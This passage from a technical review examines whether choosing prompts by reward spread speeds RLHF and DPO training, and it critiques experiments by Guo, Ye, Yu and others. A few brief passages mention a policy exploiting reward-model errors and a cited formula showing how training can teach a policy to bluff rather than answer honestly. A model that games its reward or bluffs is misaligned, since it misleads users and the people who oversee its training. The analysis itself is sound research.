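A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives likely responses almost the same score. Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five ordinary reward models and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. After normalization, the sixth had a reward variance of 0.111, while the others ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The ordinary models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, yet the true reward rose considerably faster with them than with the perfectly accurate sixth model.

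Across the six, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in the true reward, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six points, one of which was designed to have low variance.

These experiments kept the prompts fixed and changed the reward model, whereas prompt selection does the opposite. The bound applies to both because it holds whatever the source of the variance, but the correlations don't show that high-variance prompts teach more than low-variance ones under a single reward model.

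### The Beam growth equation

Larger-scale evidence comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. It gives a simple equation for how fast the average reward $R$ rises under GRPO:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward within a group of responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the speed of learning. A simplified model of training, in which each response's probability grows at a rate proportional to its advantage, explains the formula. In this model, the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the average of reward times advantage. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, the average of this product is the variance, $\sigma_R^2$. GRPO also divides the advantage by $\sigma_R$, which reduces this average to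 $\sigma_R$.

Reflection fitted the constant on one training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the reward the starting model could reach by taking the best of $k$ attempts. The equation also includes a slowdown, because the spread shrinks as the policy approaches that ceiling.

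A second equation covers particular behaviors, such as needless formatting. If a behavior appears in a share $s$ of responses, and responses with it score $g$ standard deviations higher than those without it, then the log-odds of the behavior, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, change at a rate of about $2\kappa\eta\,g\,s(1-s)$. The factor $s(1-s)$ has the same form as the variance of right-or-wrong rewards, so for a given $g$, behaviors that appear in half of the responses change fastest. A behavior spreads if $g$ is positive and dies out if $g$ is negative. Reflection measured $s$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups before reinforcement learning began, and predicted whether misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

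The 318 runs are good evidence that spread predicts the speed of training. But the equation predicts the training reward, which can also rise when a policy exploits mistakes in the reward. The predictions are also for whole components of the reward, each with many prompts, so they don't test a ranking of individual prompts.

### Why DPO is different

The DPO loss ignores the size of the score difference, so two responses that score almost alike can cause as large an update as two that score far apart. But the preference label is less reliable when the scores are close.

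Let $q$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $p$ be the policy's own prediction, computed from its implicit reward. For pairs drawn independently from the policy, the average gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2}\Big[(q - p)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

At first, $p$ is one half for every pair. Suppose 1,000 people label a pair whose scores differ by 0.1, and the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices correctly. About 525 labels push the policy one way and 475 push it back, for a net push of 50. If the scores differ by 4, about 982 labels push one way and 18 the other, for a net push of 964.

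A developer usually buys only one label per pair, though, and that label causes a full-sized update toward whichever response it favors. Over many near-tied pairs these updates tend to cancel, but they leave some noise. In reinforcement learning without GRPO's division, small score differences shrink this noise along with the signal. In DPO with human labels they shrink only the signal, so near-tied prompts can be slightly harmful as well as a waste of labels.

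The coin-toss argument fails when the reward model supplies the labels. The response with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by only 0.01 points, so $q$ is 0 or 1. If the small leads follow a pattern, such as slightly higher scores for longer answers, the updates add up across prompts instead of canceling. Guo and colleagues chose winners this way in their main comparison.

### The two theorems on preference variance

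The first theorem of Guo and colleagues adapts the 2023 gradient bound to DPO:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8\,\beta\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

PVar here is the formal version, based on the policy's implicit reward. The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick a threshold $c$ and separate the pairs whose predicted preference $p$ is within $c$ of one half from the rest.
2. The constant part of the weights, one half, cancels because both responses come from the same distribution. The pairs near one half then contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma c$.
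3. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other pairs have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$.
4. The sum is smallest when $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$. This gives a constant of about 7.56, which the paper rounds up to 8.

The cube root makes the bound insensitive to differences in PVar. In the earlier table of four prompts, the stepped prompt had about 190 times the PVar of the flat one, but its bound would be only 5.8 times as high. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz directly gives a tighter bound, $2\beta L\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$, which would be 14 times as high for the stepped prompt as for the flat one.

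A more serious problem is that the theorem implies a zero gradient at the start of training, when the formal PVar is zero for every prompt. DPO normally starts from this point, yet it does learn.

Appendix B of the paper explains the contradiction. The proof draws both the "winner" and the "loser" independently from the policy, without comparing them. The winner is the response drawn first, which is equivalent to labelling each pair at random. In the gradient formula above, $q$ is therefore one half for every pair, so the average update only pulls $p$ back toward one half. This undoes the preferences the policy has learned and returns it toward the reference policy. The theorem is correct for that loss, but DPO with real labels uses a different loss.

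A bound that includes the labels is easy to derive. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the formula with $q$ and $p$ gives

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 2\,\beta\,L\,\gamma\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}_{\text{policy}}(x)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}_{\text{labels}}(x)}\right)$$

where the second term is the variance of the labeller's preference probability $q$. At the start of training the first term is zero and only the second remains. An external reward model estimates that second term if its scores predict the labellers' choices well. So there is a sound reason to expect small average gradients from low-PVar prompts early in training, provided that people label independently drawn pairs. If the reward model picks the winners, $q$ is always 0 or 1, and the second term takes its maximum value for every prompt without ties.

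The second theorem is supposed to justify estimating PVar once, before training, with an external reward model. It replaces $\mathrm{PVar}(x)$ in the first bound with the estimate plus an error:

$$2\sup_y|\hat r_\theta - r_\phi| \;+\; 2\sup_y|r_\phi - r^*| \;+\; 6\,\mathrm{TV}$$

The first term is the largest disagreement between the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ and the reward model $r_\phi$ over all possible responses. The second is the reward model's largest error against the true reward $r^*$. The third, the total variation distance, measures how far the distribution of response pairs has moved since the start of training. (The steps in Appendix C actually give a coefficient of 4 on the second term. The stated version still holds, because one can compare $\hat r_\theta$ with $r_\phi$ directly and skip $r^*$.)

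PVar can't exceed 0.25 for any prompt, so when the error is above 0.25, the bound doesn't distinguish this prompt from any other. At the start of training, $\hat r_\theta$ is zero, and the first term is twice the largest absolute score that the reward model would give to any response. Shifting all the scores by a constant can reduce this term, but never below the gap between the best and worst scores. For the wedding prompt, that gap is at least 4.0, or 16 times the maximum PVar. For the Australia prompt, the gap is 0.2 among the four sampled responses, but it could be larger because the term covers every possible response, including gibberish.

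The third term is also very restrictive, because it exceeds 0.25 by itself once the distance passes about 4%. Guo and colleagues argue that DPO's built-in penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty restrains the KL divergence, which they note limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality. But guaranteeing a distance below 4% this way would require a divergence under about 0.002 nats per response, and a policy that close to its starting point has hardly been trained. They also take their good results as a sign that the error terms are small enough in practice. But the method could work for other reasons, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee in realistic conditions.

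### What an upper bound leaves open

Even a sound upper bound on the gradient only limits how much a low-spread prompt can teach. Guo and colleagues write that selecting a prompt for high PVar is effective because it raises this bound, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

Suppose a toy policy has one adjustable number per response and $N$ equally likely responses, half of which score 1 and half 0. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 for any $N$, but the size of the gradient is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.35 with two responses and 0.005 with 10,000. Real policies share parameters between responses, so the updates from good responses can add up if those responses have something in common. If the high-scoring wedding speeches are all funnier than the others, their updates point in a similar direction. If they score higher because of arbitrary invented details, the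 updates mostly cancel and the gradient is small despite the wide spread.

The theory therefore supports dropping prompts with almost no spread better than it supports ranking the rest. It doesn't imply that a model will learn more from the top tenth of prompts than from the middle.

Training only on low-spread prompts may still work. Adam, the optimizer that most of these experiments use, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. Razin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a low-spread prompt in a batch with high-spread ones, because its share of the total remains negligible. But if every prompt in the training set has a low spread, Adam makes all the updates larger. The result then depends on whether the small differences in score are accurate.

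Finally, a large gradient can make the model worse. Of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every starting policy and the largest rise in its own reward. But RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise more than with the other reward models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a formula for a policy that sometimes answers honestly and sometimes bluffs. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of reward, the push toward bluffing is proportional to $h(1-h)(b - pr)$, where $h$ is the share of honest answers, $b$ is the reward for a bluff, and an honest answer earns $r$ with probability $p$. If a bluff always earns 0.5 and an honest answer earns 1 point 30% of the time, training teaches the policy to bluff, and does so fastest when half of the responses are honest.

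## Does training on high-spread prompts improve DPO?

Guo and colleagues found that DPO models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar scored one to two points higher, on average, than models trained on a random half. Ye and colleagues also got better results by favoring prompts with a wide best-worst gap, although they rewrote the prompts before training on them. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, and the two papers don't show which measure of spread works best.

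### Top, random and bottom halves

Guo and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took prompts from UltraFeedback (about 60,000 prompts) and Chatbot Arena Conversations (33,000). They sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and estimated PVar from the scores. Then they trained separate models on the top half of the prompts by PVar, the bottom half, and a random half. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

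The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, all in percent.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval: top | random | bottom | Arena-Hard: top | random | bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
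| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

The top half beat the random half in every row, by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. Without the correction for length, its average lead on AlpacaEval was 1.2 points, and the two halves tied in one row.

On Arena-Hard, the random half did no better on average than the bottom half, which beat it in two of the four rows. We would expect the random half to score midway between the top and bottom halves, because it contains about as many high-PVar prompts as low-PVar ones. The theory mainly supports dropping prompts with almost no spread, and this experiment doesn't test that separately, because the bottom half also includes prompts with moderate spread.

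Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points. If the scores were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of 1.4 to 2.8 points, larger than the 1.3-point lead for Llama on UltraFeedback. The actual error in the difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the models answered the same test questions. But the paper reports no repeated runs with a different random half or training seed, so we don't know how much the scores vary between runs.

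The closest thing to a repeat is a second set of runs with DPO's $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The top half again beat the random half every time, by an average of 1.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. However, the three Arena-Hard scores for Mistral on Chatbot Arena prompts are 20.4, 18.0 and 16.7 at both settings. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match on all three scores, so one set may be a copying error.

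High-spread prompts have an average length-controlled lead of 1.7 points across the eight comparisons from the two settings. If each difference had an independent error of about 2.1 points, the average would have a standard error of 0.75, and chance would be unlikely to explain the lead. The comparisons share prompts and test questions, so this calculation understates the error. Still, the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

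The paper also examines whether high-PVar prompts produce larger gradients, but its evidence consists of plots of the training loss and of the margin between chosen and rejected responses. For Llama on Chatbot Arena prompts, the loss fell fastest and ended lowest when training on the top half of prompts by PVar. This is weak evidence about the model's quality. A very good response is easier to tell apart from a very bad one than from a similar one, so the loss should fall faster on pairs with a wide reward gap whether or not the model's own answers improve.

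In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a user asked why turkeys became the official food of Thanksgiving. The model trained on low-PVar prompts accepted the premise, while the one trained on high-PVar prompts pointed out that turkey has no official status. Guo and colleagues suggest that high-PVar prompts often reflect human disagreement about complex criteria. This is backwards, because PVar is low when people are evenly split.

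### PVar against the best-worst gap

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues compared picking the top half of prompts by PVar with picking it by the best-worst gap. They trained Llama on prompts from two other datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and WebGPT, a set of 20,000 questions and answers. They repeated the selection with Skywork reward models of three sizes. Each cell shows the raw AlpacaEval win rate, then the length-controlled one.

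| Prompts | Reward model | Top half by PVar | Top half by gap | Bottom half by PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8B | 40.9 / 35.1 | 38.9 / 34.7 | 38.0 / 35.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 3B | 41.1 / 35.8 | 39.1 / 33.7 | 39.0 / 34.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 1B | 39.9 / 36.4 | 38.9 / 35.3 | 38.2 / 33.8 |
| WebGPT | 8B | 40.9 / 35.4 | 39.5 / 34.9 | 37.8 / 33.7 |
| WebGPT | 3B | 40.6 / 36.3 | 38.9 / 34.6 | 38.2 / 33.6 |
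| WebGPT | 1B | 40.1 / 35.2 | 38.6 / 34.3 | 38.1 / 34.1 |

PVar won every comparison, by an average of 1.6 points on the raw win rate and 1.1 with length control. Guo and colleagues say its lead widens significantly with the 1B reward model, which they take as a sign that PVar handles noisy scores better. The table only partly supports this. With length control, the average lead grew from about 0.5 points with the 8B model to 1.0 with the 1B model, but it was largest with the 3B model, at 1.9. On the raw win rate, it shrank from 1.7 points with the 8B model to about 1.3 with the 1B model. The table better supports a more practical claim, that a small reward model selects prompts about as well as a large one.

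PVar's lead is surprisingly large. The two measures disagree most about which prompts belong at the very top, but that doesn't affect the selection when the developer keeps half of the pool. Only prompts near the middle of the ranking can be in one top half and not the other. If the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9, for example, their top halves would share about 86% of their prompts, and the whole difference in results would have to come from the remaining 14%. Even more surprisingly, the top half by gap did worse than the *bottom* half by PVar on the length-controlled win rate in two of the three HH-RLHF rows. Noise is a plausible explanation, but this experiment has no random half to help judge how much of it there is.

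### Training on a tenth of the prompts

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original preference pairs instead of Llama's own responses. They trained one model on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar and another on the whole dataset, and tested the second at several checkpoints.

| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
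| None (starting model) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% by PVar | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Whole dataset, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Whole dataset, end of training | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The paper describes its UltraFeedback labels as human annotations, but GPT-4 produced them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, describes the annotations as GPT-4-based and reports that an independent reward model sometimes scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. So the experiment is evidence about needing fewer labels from a language model, and applying it to human labels is an extrapolation.

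The paper calls the win rate of 37.0% significantly higher than the peak of 36.5%, but the half-point difference is well within the standard error. The length-controlled lead of 1.8 points is more substantial. The safest conclusion is that training on a tenth of the prompts worked about as well as training on all of them, which would still be a large reduction in the number of training prompts.

It is unclear how much of that saving comes from PVar, because there is no model trained on a random tenth of the prompts. Perhaps any 6,000 prompts would have been enough. The model trained on the whole dataset reached its best score after about 64% of the data, so the later prompts didn't improve it. But Ye and colleagues found that the number of prompts mattered a lot for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. One round of DPO brought it to 51.6% on Arena-Hard with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 53.2% with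 20,000 and 58.9% with 60,000. If Llama behaves like Gemma, a random tenth would have done worse than the full dataset, and much of the saving comes from PVar.

This experiment separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the response pairs better than the comparison of halves does. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed, so other models wrote its responses. The PVar scores came from Llama's responses, so a high-PVar prompt didn't necessarily come with a pair that had a wide reward gap.

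The source of the pairs seems to matter at least as much as the choice of prompts. Llama reached 34.9% with length control when it trained on its own best and worst responses to a random half of the UltraFeedback prompts, and 32.5% when it trained on the original pairs for every prompt. This 2.4-point difference is nearly twice what PVar selection then added.

### Eight ways of weighting prompts in eva

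Ye and colleagues tested more measures, but as part of a longer procedure. They first trained Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with ordinary DPO, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 41.3% to 51.6%. For the next round they did the following:

1. Sample six responses to each of the same prompts and score them with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.
2. Draw a quarter of the prompts at random, with chances proportional to the measure under test.
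3. Have a language model rewrite each drawn prompt into several new ones, for example by adding constraints or moving to a related topic.
4. Mix the rewritten prompts with originals in a ratio of four to one, and train on the best and worst responses.

| Weight given to each prompt | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Equal | 57.5 | 53.4 |
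| Best minus worst | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Best minus average | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Best minus second-best | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Reward variance | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| One divided by the best-worst gap | 52.3 | 53.8 |

On Arena-Hard, equal weights gained 5.9 points over the first round, and weighting by the gap added another 2.6. So about two thirds of eva's improvement came from rewriting prompts and training for another round. Favoring narrow gaps scored 5.2 points lower than equal weights, which is the strongest sign in either paper that low-spread prompts are a poor choice.

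The results differ on AlpacaEval, where weighting by variance beat equal weights by about a point and favoring narrow gaps also did slightly better. Of the six weightings in the table, only the three gap measures improved on the first-round model, by one point at most. Rewriting makes prompts more complex, which may help more on a benchmark of difficult prompts like Arena-Hard.

All runs used one random seed. On 500 test prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of up to 3.1 points. The lead of weighting by the gap over equal weighting is within that range, but its 7.8-point lead over weighting by the inverse gap is well outside it.

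Ye and colleagues also tried weighting prompts by their average reward, favoring high averages in one run and low averages in another. These runs scored 58.5% and 56.7% on Arena-Hard, both better than weighting by variance. A low average can pick out prompts on which the policy always fails, which any measure of spread misses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat model in production, describes choosing prompts with either low reward scores or high reward variance for online reinforcement learning. The developers changed many things between versions, so the growth in user engagement they report doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

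### Why did variance do so much worse than the gap?

Ye and colleagues argue that variance misses something important, because two prompts can have the same variance and very different ranges of reward. They also report that variance and their own measure are only weakly correlated. But with six responses, the variance $s^2$ can't stray far from the best-worst gap $g$:

$$0.1\,g^2 \;\le\; s^2 \;\le\; 0.3\,g^2$$

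For a given gap between the best and worst of six scores, the variance is lowest when the other four lie exactly halfway between them, and highest when three responses tie for best and three tie for worst. If two prompts have the same variance, their gaps can therefore differ by a factor of at most 1.7. Unless most prompts have similar gaps, variance and gap must rank them in much the same order. The weak correlation may refer to another version of the gap measure, such as best minus average, which is less closely related to variance.

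If the gap and variance rank prompts similarly, they differ only in how strongly they favor the top prompts. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so a prompt with three times another's gap is three times as likely to be selected under gap weighting and roughly nine times as likely under variance weighting. This could hurt training if sampling keeps drawing the same few extreme prompts. But Ye and colleagues also tried taking only the prompts with the widest gaps, which favors the top even more strongly, and the model scored 59.5% after rewriting. The strength of the weighting therefore doesn't easily explain why variance did 5 points worse than both a milder and a stricter version of nearly the same ranking. The low score may come from a single unlucky run or from repeated draws of the same prompts.

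### Selection without rewriting

In two of eva's runs, Ye and colleagues skipped the rewriting and trained only on the selected subset. Arena-Hard scores rose from 51.6% to 55.3% when they used the gap as a weight, and to 56.1% when they directly selected the prompts with the widest gaps. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores fell slightly, from 55.0% to 54.2% and 54.1% respectively.

These runs are the closest to plain prompt selection, but they have no random subset of the same size for comparison, so the gain of about 4 points could come from the extra round of training alone. The nearest substitute is a second round on 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, without selection or rewriting. It reached 59.8%, well above the selection-only runs and almost level with the full eva procedure. But it isn't a fair control, because it used more prompts and the model hadn't trained on them before.

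We can't assume how a random subset would have performed, because extra rounds had very different effects in different runs. A second round of ordinary DPO on unselected prompts raised the result by 8.2 points with 10,000 prompts per round, but lowered it by 6.2 points, from 53.2% to 47.0%, with 20,000. Since both changes are larger than 4 points, a 4-point gain is weak evidence that selection helped.

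### Can the two results be combined?

PVar beat the gap in one paper, and the gap beat variance in the other, but the experiments differ too much to combine these results into a single ranking.

| | Guo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B after a round of DPO |
| Reward model | Skywork (1B, 3B and 8B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
| Responses per prompt | 5 | 6 |
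| Selection rule | Keep the top half | Draw a quarter, weighted by the measure |
| Prompts used in training | Original | Mostly rewritten |
| Measures compared | PVar and gap | Gap, variance and others |
| Benchmark showing the difference | AlpacaEval | Mainly Arena-Hard |

Neither paper compares PVar with reward variance, and the result would depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. When scores are close together, PVar and variance rank prompts almost the same way, so in eva's test PVar would have performed about as well as variance and worse than the gap. Guo and colleagues found the opposite order for PVar and the gap. If scores are far apart, PVar could rank prompts differently from both variance and the gap.

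The rewriting in eva is also a problem because a measure that works well for choosing prompts to rewrite may not work well for choosing prompts to train on. The new prompts may have quite different spreads from the originals. For example, a simple question with nearly identical answers could become a useful prompt once the rewriter adds constraints, or it could stay trivial.

Wide-spread prompts did better than narrow-spread ones in most comparisons across both papers. But in the comparison of halves and in all of eva's DPO runs, each pair consisted of a prompt's best and worst responses, so wider gaps within the pairs may explain some or all of the advantage.

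## Why do some experiments find low-spread prompts better?

In the experiments where low-spread prompts did better, selecting for low spread seems mostly to have removed prompts on which a model sometimes fails badly. One very bad response makes the gap between a prompt's best and worst rewards wide, so a filter for narrow gaps drops such prompts. In the largest of these experiments, two other filters that use only the worst response account for most of the improvement.

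### RIP's three filters

Yu and colleagues call their method Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or RIP. They assume that a poor prompt leads to poor responses as well as varied ones. They pair each prompt's best response with its worst, and keep the prompt only if it passes three tests:

- The rejected response has a reward above the median for all prompts.
- The rejected response is longer than the median.
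- The best-worst gap is smaller than the median.

They tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the medians worked best.

The main experiment used 20,000 prompts from WildChat, each the first message of a real conversation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. 4,538 prompts passed all three tests. If the tests were unrelated, one prompt in eight, or 2,500, would have passed, so the tests often remove the same prompts.

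| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Passed both tests of the rejected response | 6,762 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Passed all three tests | 4,538 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The 9.4-point gain in length-controlled win rate is several times larger than any gain Guo and colleagues got by choosing high-spread prompts over random ones. The smaller training set doesn't explain the gain. When Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool down to 20,000 prompts, the win rate was 58.5%.

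The method also worked on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 40,000 prompts and 32 responses to each. Training on the 17,725 prompts that passed gave 82.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 70.5% for training on all 40,000. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 67.7%, compared with 54.3%.

### What the gap filter adds

Only one of the three tests, the gap filter, concerns spread, and comparing the last two rows of the table shows its effect. The filter removed a third of the remaining prompts and raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 points, Arena-Hard by 0.8 and WildBench by 0.1, differences small enough to be noise. The two tests of the rejected response supplied the other 8.7 points of the 9.4-point gain in length-controlled win rate. The gap filter added 4.3 points to the raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but most of this disappears after the correction for length, so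 longer answers may account for it.

(The appendix gives the last cut-off as a gap *greater* than 0.042, which is probably a misprint. The main text describes keeping small gaps. Two thirds of the prompts that passed the first two tests also passed this one, and that makes sense only for small gaps, because a good worst response leaves less room for a wide gap.)

Yu and colleagues also tried each filter alone. They scored the trained model by the average ArmoRM reward of its answers to 470 validation prompts.

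| Prompts kept | Number | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 0.1831 |
| Random | 10,000 | 0.1820 |
| Narrowest half by gap | 10,000 | 0.1854 |
| Narrowest quarter by gap | 5,000 | 0.1841 |
| Widest half by gap | 10,000 | 0.1799 |
| Best half by reward of the rejected response | 10,000 | 0.1857 |
| Longest half by length of the rejected response | 10,000 | 0.1857 |
| Passed all three tests | 4,538 | 0.1898 |

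The half of the prompts with the widest reward spread did worse than a random sample of the same size, by 0.0021, and the half with the narrowest spread did better, by 0.0034. This is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found. These differences are about a third and a half of the 0.0067 that the whole method gained on this scale. Noise is probably smaller than either difference, since four models trained on 10,000 prompts with different minimum numbers of topic tags scored between 0.1812 and 0.1826.

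The gap filter alone is nearly as good as either test of the rejected response. It adds little after them because it mostly removes the same prompts. But when the two tests are applied after the gap filter, to the half of prompts with the narrowest gaps, they raise the validation reward from 0.1854 to 0.1898, which is most of the total gain. The quality of the worst response therefore seems to matter more than the gap, which is a rough indicator of it. However, ArmoRM also chose the training pairs, so part of any rise in this reward could come from exploiting its errors.

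The same pattern appears in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, written by various models and rated by people. The validation reward was 0.1482 for the quarter of prompts with the narrowest spread, 0.1458 for all prompts and 0.1441 for the quarter with the widest spread. However, the best version of RIP on HelpSteer2 filtered prompts only by length, so its gain in length-controlled win rate, from 25.2% to 34.6%, is not evidence about spread. Yu and colleagues also left out the gap filter in their best runs on synthetic prompts.

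### The prompts that RIP removes

To find out how the filters change the training set, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model rate WildChat prompts from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful for training). They counted a prompt as low-quality if both models rated it 4 or 5. They also had both models answer each prompt three times, and counted a prompt as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

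| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Reward of the rejected response | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Length of the rejected response | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Best-worst gap | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The gap filter was the weakest in both respects. The tests of the rejected response remove unsafe prompts thoroughly because refusals are short and receive low rewards. They also removed 804 script fragments and 279 story excerpts, none of which contained instructions for the model.

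However, many of the prompts that RIP removes are acceptable. If the percentages hold for the whole pool, about 15,400 of the 20,000 prompts were acceptable, and RIP kept only about 4,100 of those. One group of 646 removed prompts asked for a "very short, concise & clear" reply to a message. That request is clear, but a good reply is too short to pass the length test. The gap filter removed vague requests such as "alignment in excel vb.net", but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with wide gaps are not necessarily low-quality.

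A direct test of prompt quality also casts doubt on their explanation. Yu and colleagues had the 405-billion-parameter model judge the prompts without any responses, and kept the 4,299 it judged useful. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.5%, compared with 48.4% for all prompts, while the Arena-Hard score rose to 42.0%, about a point below RIP's. Removing bad prompts may explain the gain on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval the responses evidently contain information that the prompts don't.

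Removing unsafe prompts changes what the model learns as well as how efficiently it learns. A model trained on the filtered set gets no practice in choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer. RIP would probably drop "How to hack a computer?", which Guo and colleagues use as an example of a valuable high-spread prompt. None of the three benchmarks measures safety, and Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluations to future work. A developer who used this filter would need to teach refusals some other way.

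### Low variance across different models

*AIR* supports low spread with a different kind of measurement. It took instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and gathered five responses to each from different language models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the responses from 0 to 9. *AIR* then split the instructions into three groups by the variance of their grades: at most 1.5, from 1.5 to 3, and above 3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on the low-variance group beat models trained on the others by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as a second judge, the low-variance group again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a suite of coding, math and reasoning tests.

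*AIR*'s explanation is that when all the responses are about equally good, the policy has to learn subtle preferences instead of how to avoid obvious errors. But the low-variance group also contains fewer bad responses. Most of the models had average scores between 6 and 7, so high variance usually means that at least one response was poor.

Another comparison in *AIR* suggests how much response quality could matter. Pairs whose chosen response had a grade of at least 8 trained better models than those with a grade of 6 or less, by 9.35 points on average, even though the score differences within the pairs were similar. The comparison of variance groups did not hold response quality constant. In a later run, which used pairs already selected for high grades and moderate score differences, selecting for low variance still added 1.07 points on average. RIP's gap filter likewise had only a small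 effect after other filters had accounted for quality.

### Small gaps in implicit reward

A third result also favors small gaps, but the gaps are in implicit reward. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to compute the implicit reward of both responses in existing preference pairs. They subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest result, and train a different model on those pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

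| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all four datasets, by 1.1 points on average. This modest lead is similar in size to the one high-PVar prompts had in the opposing experiments.

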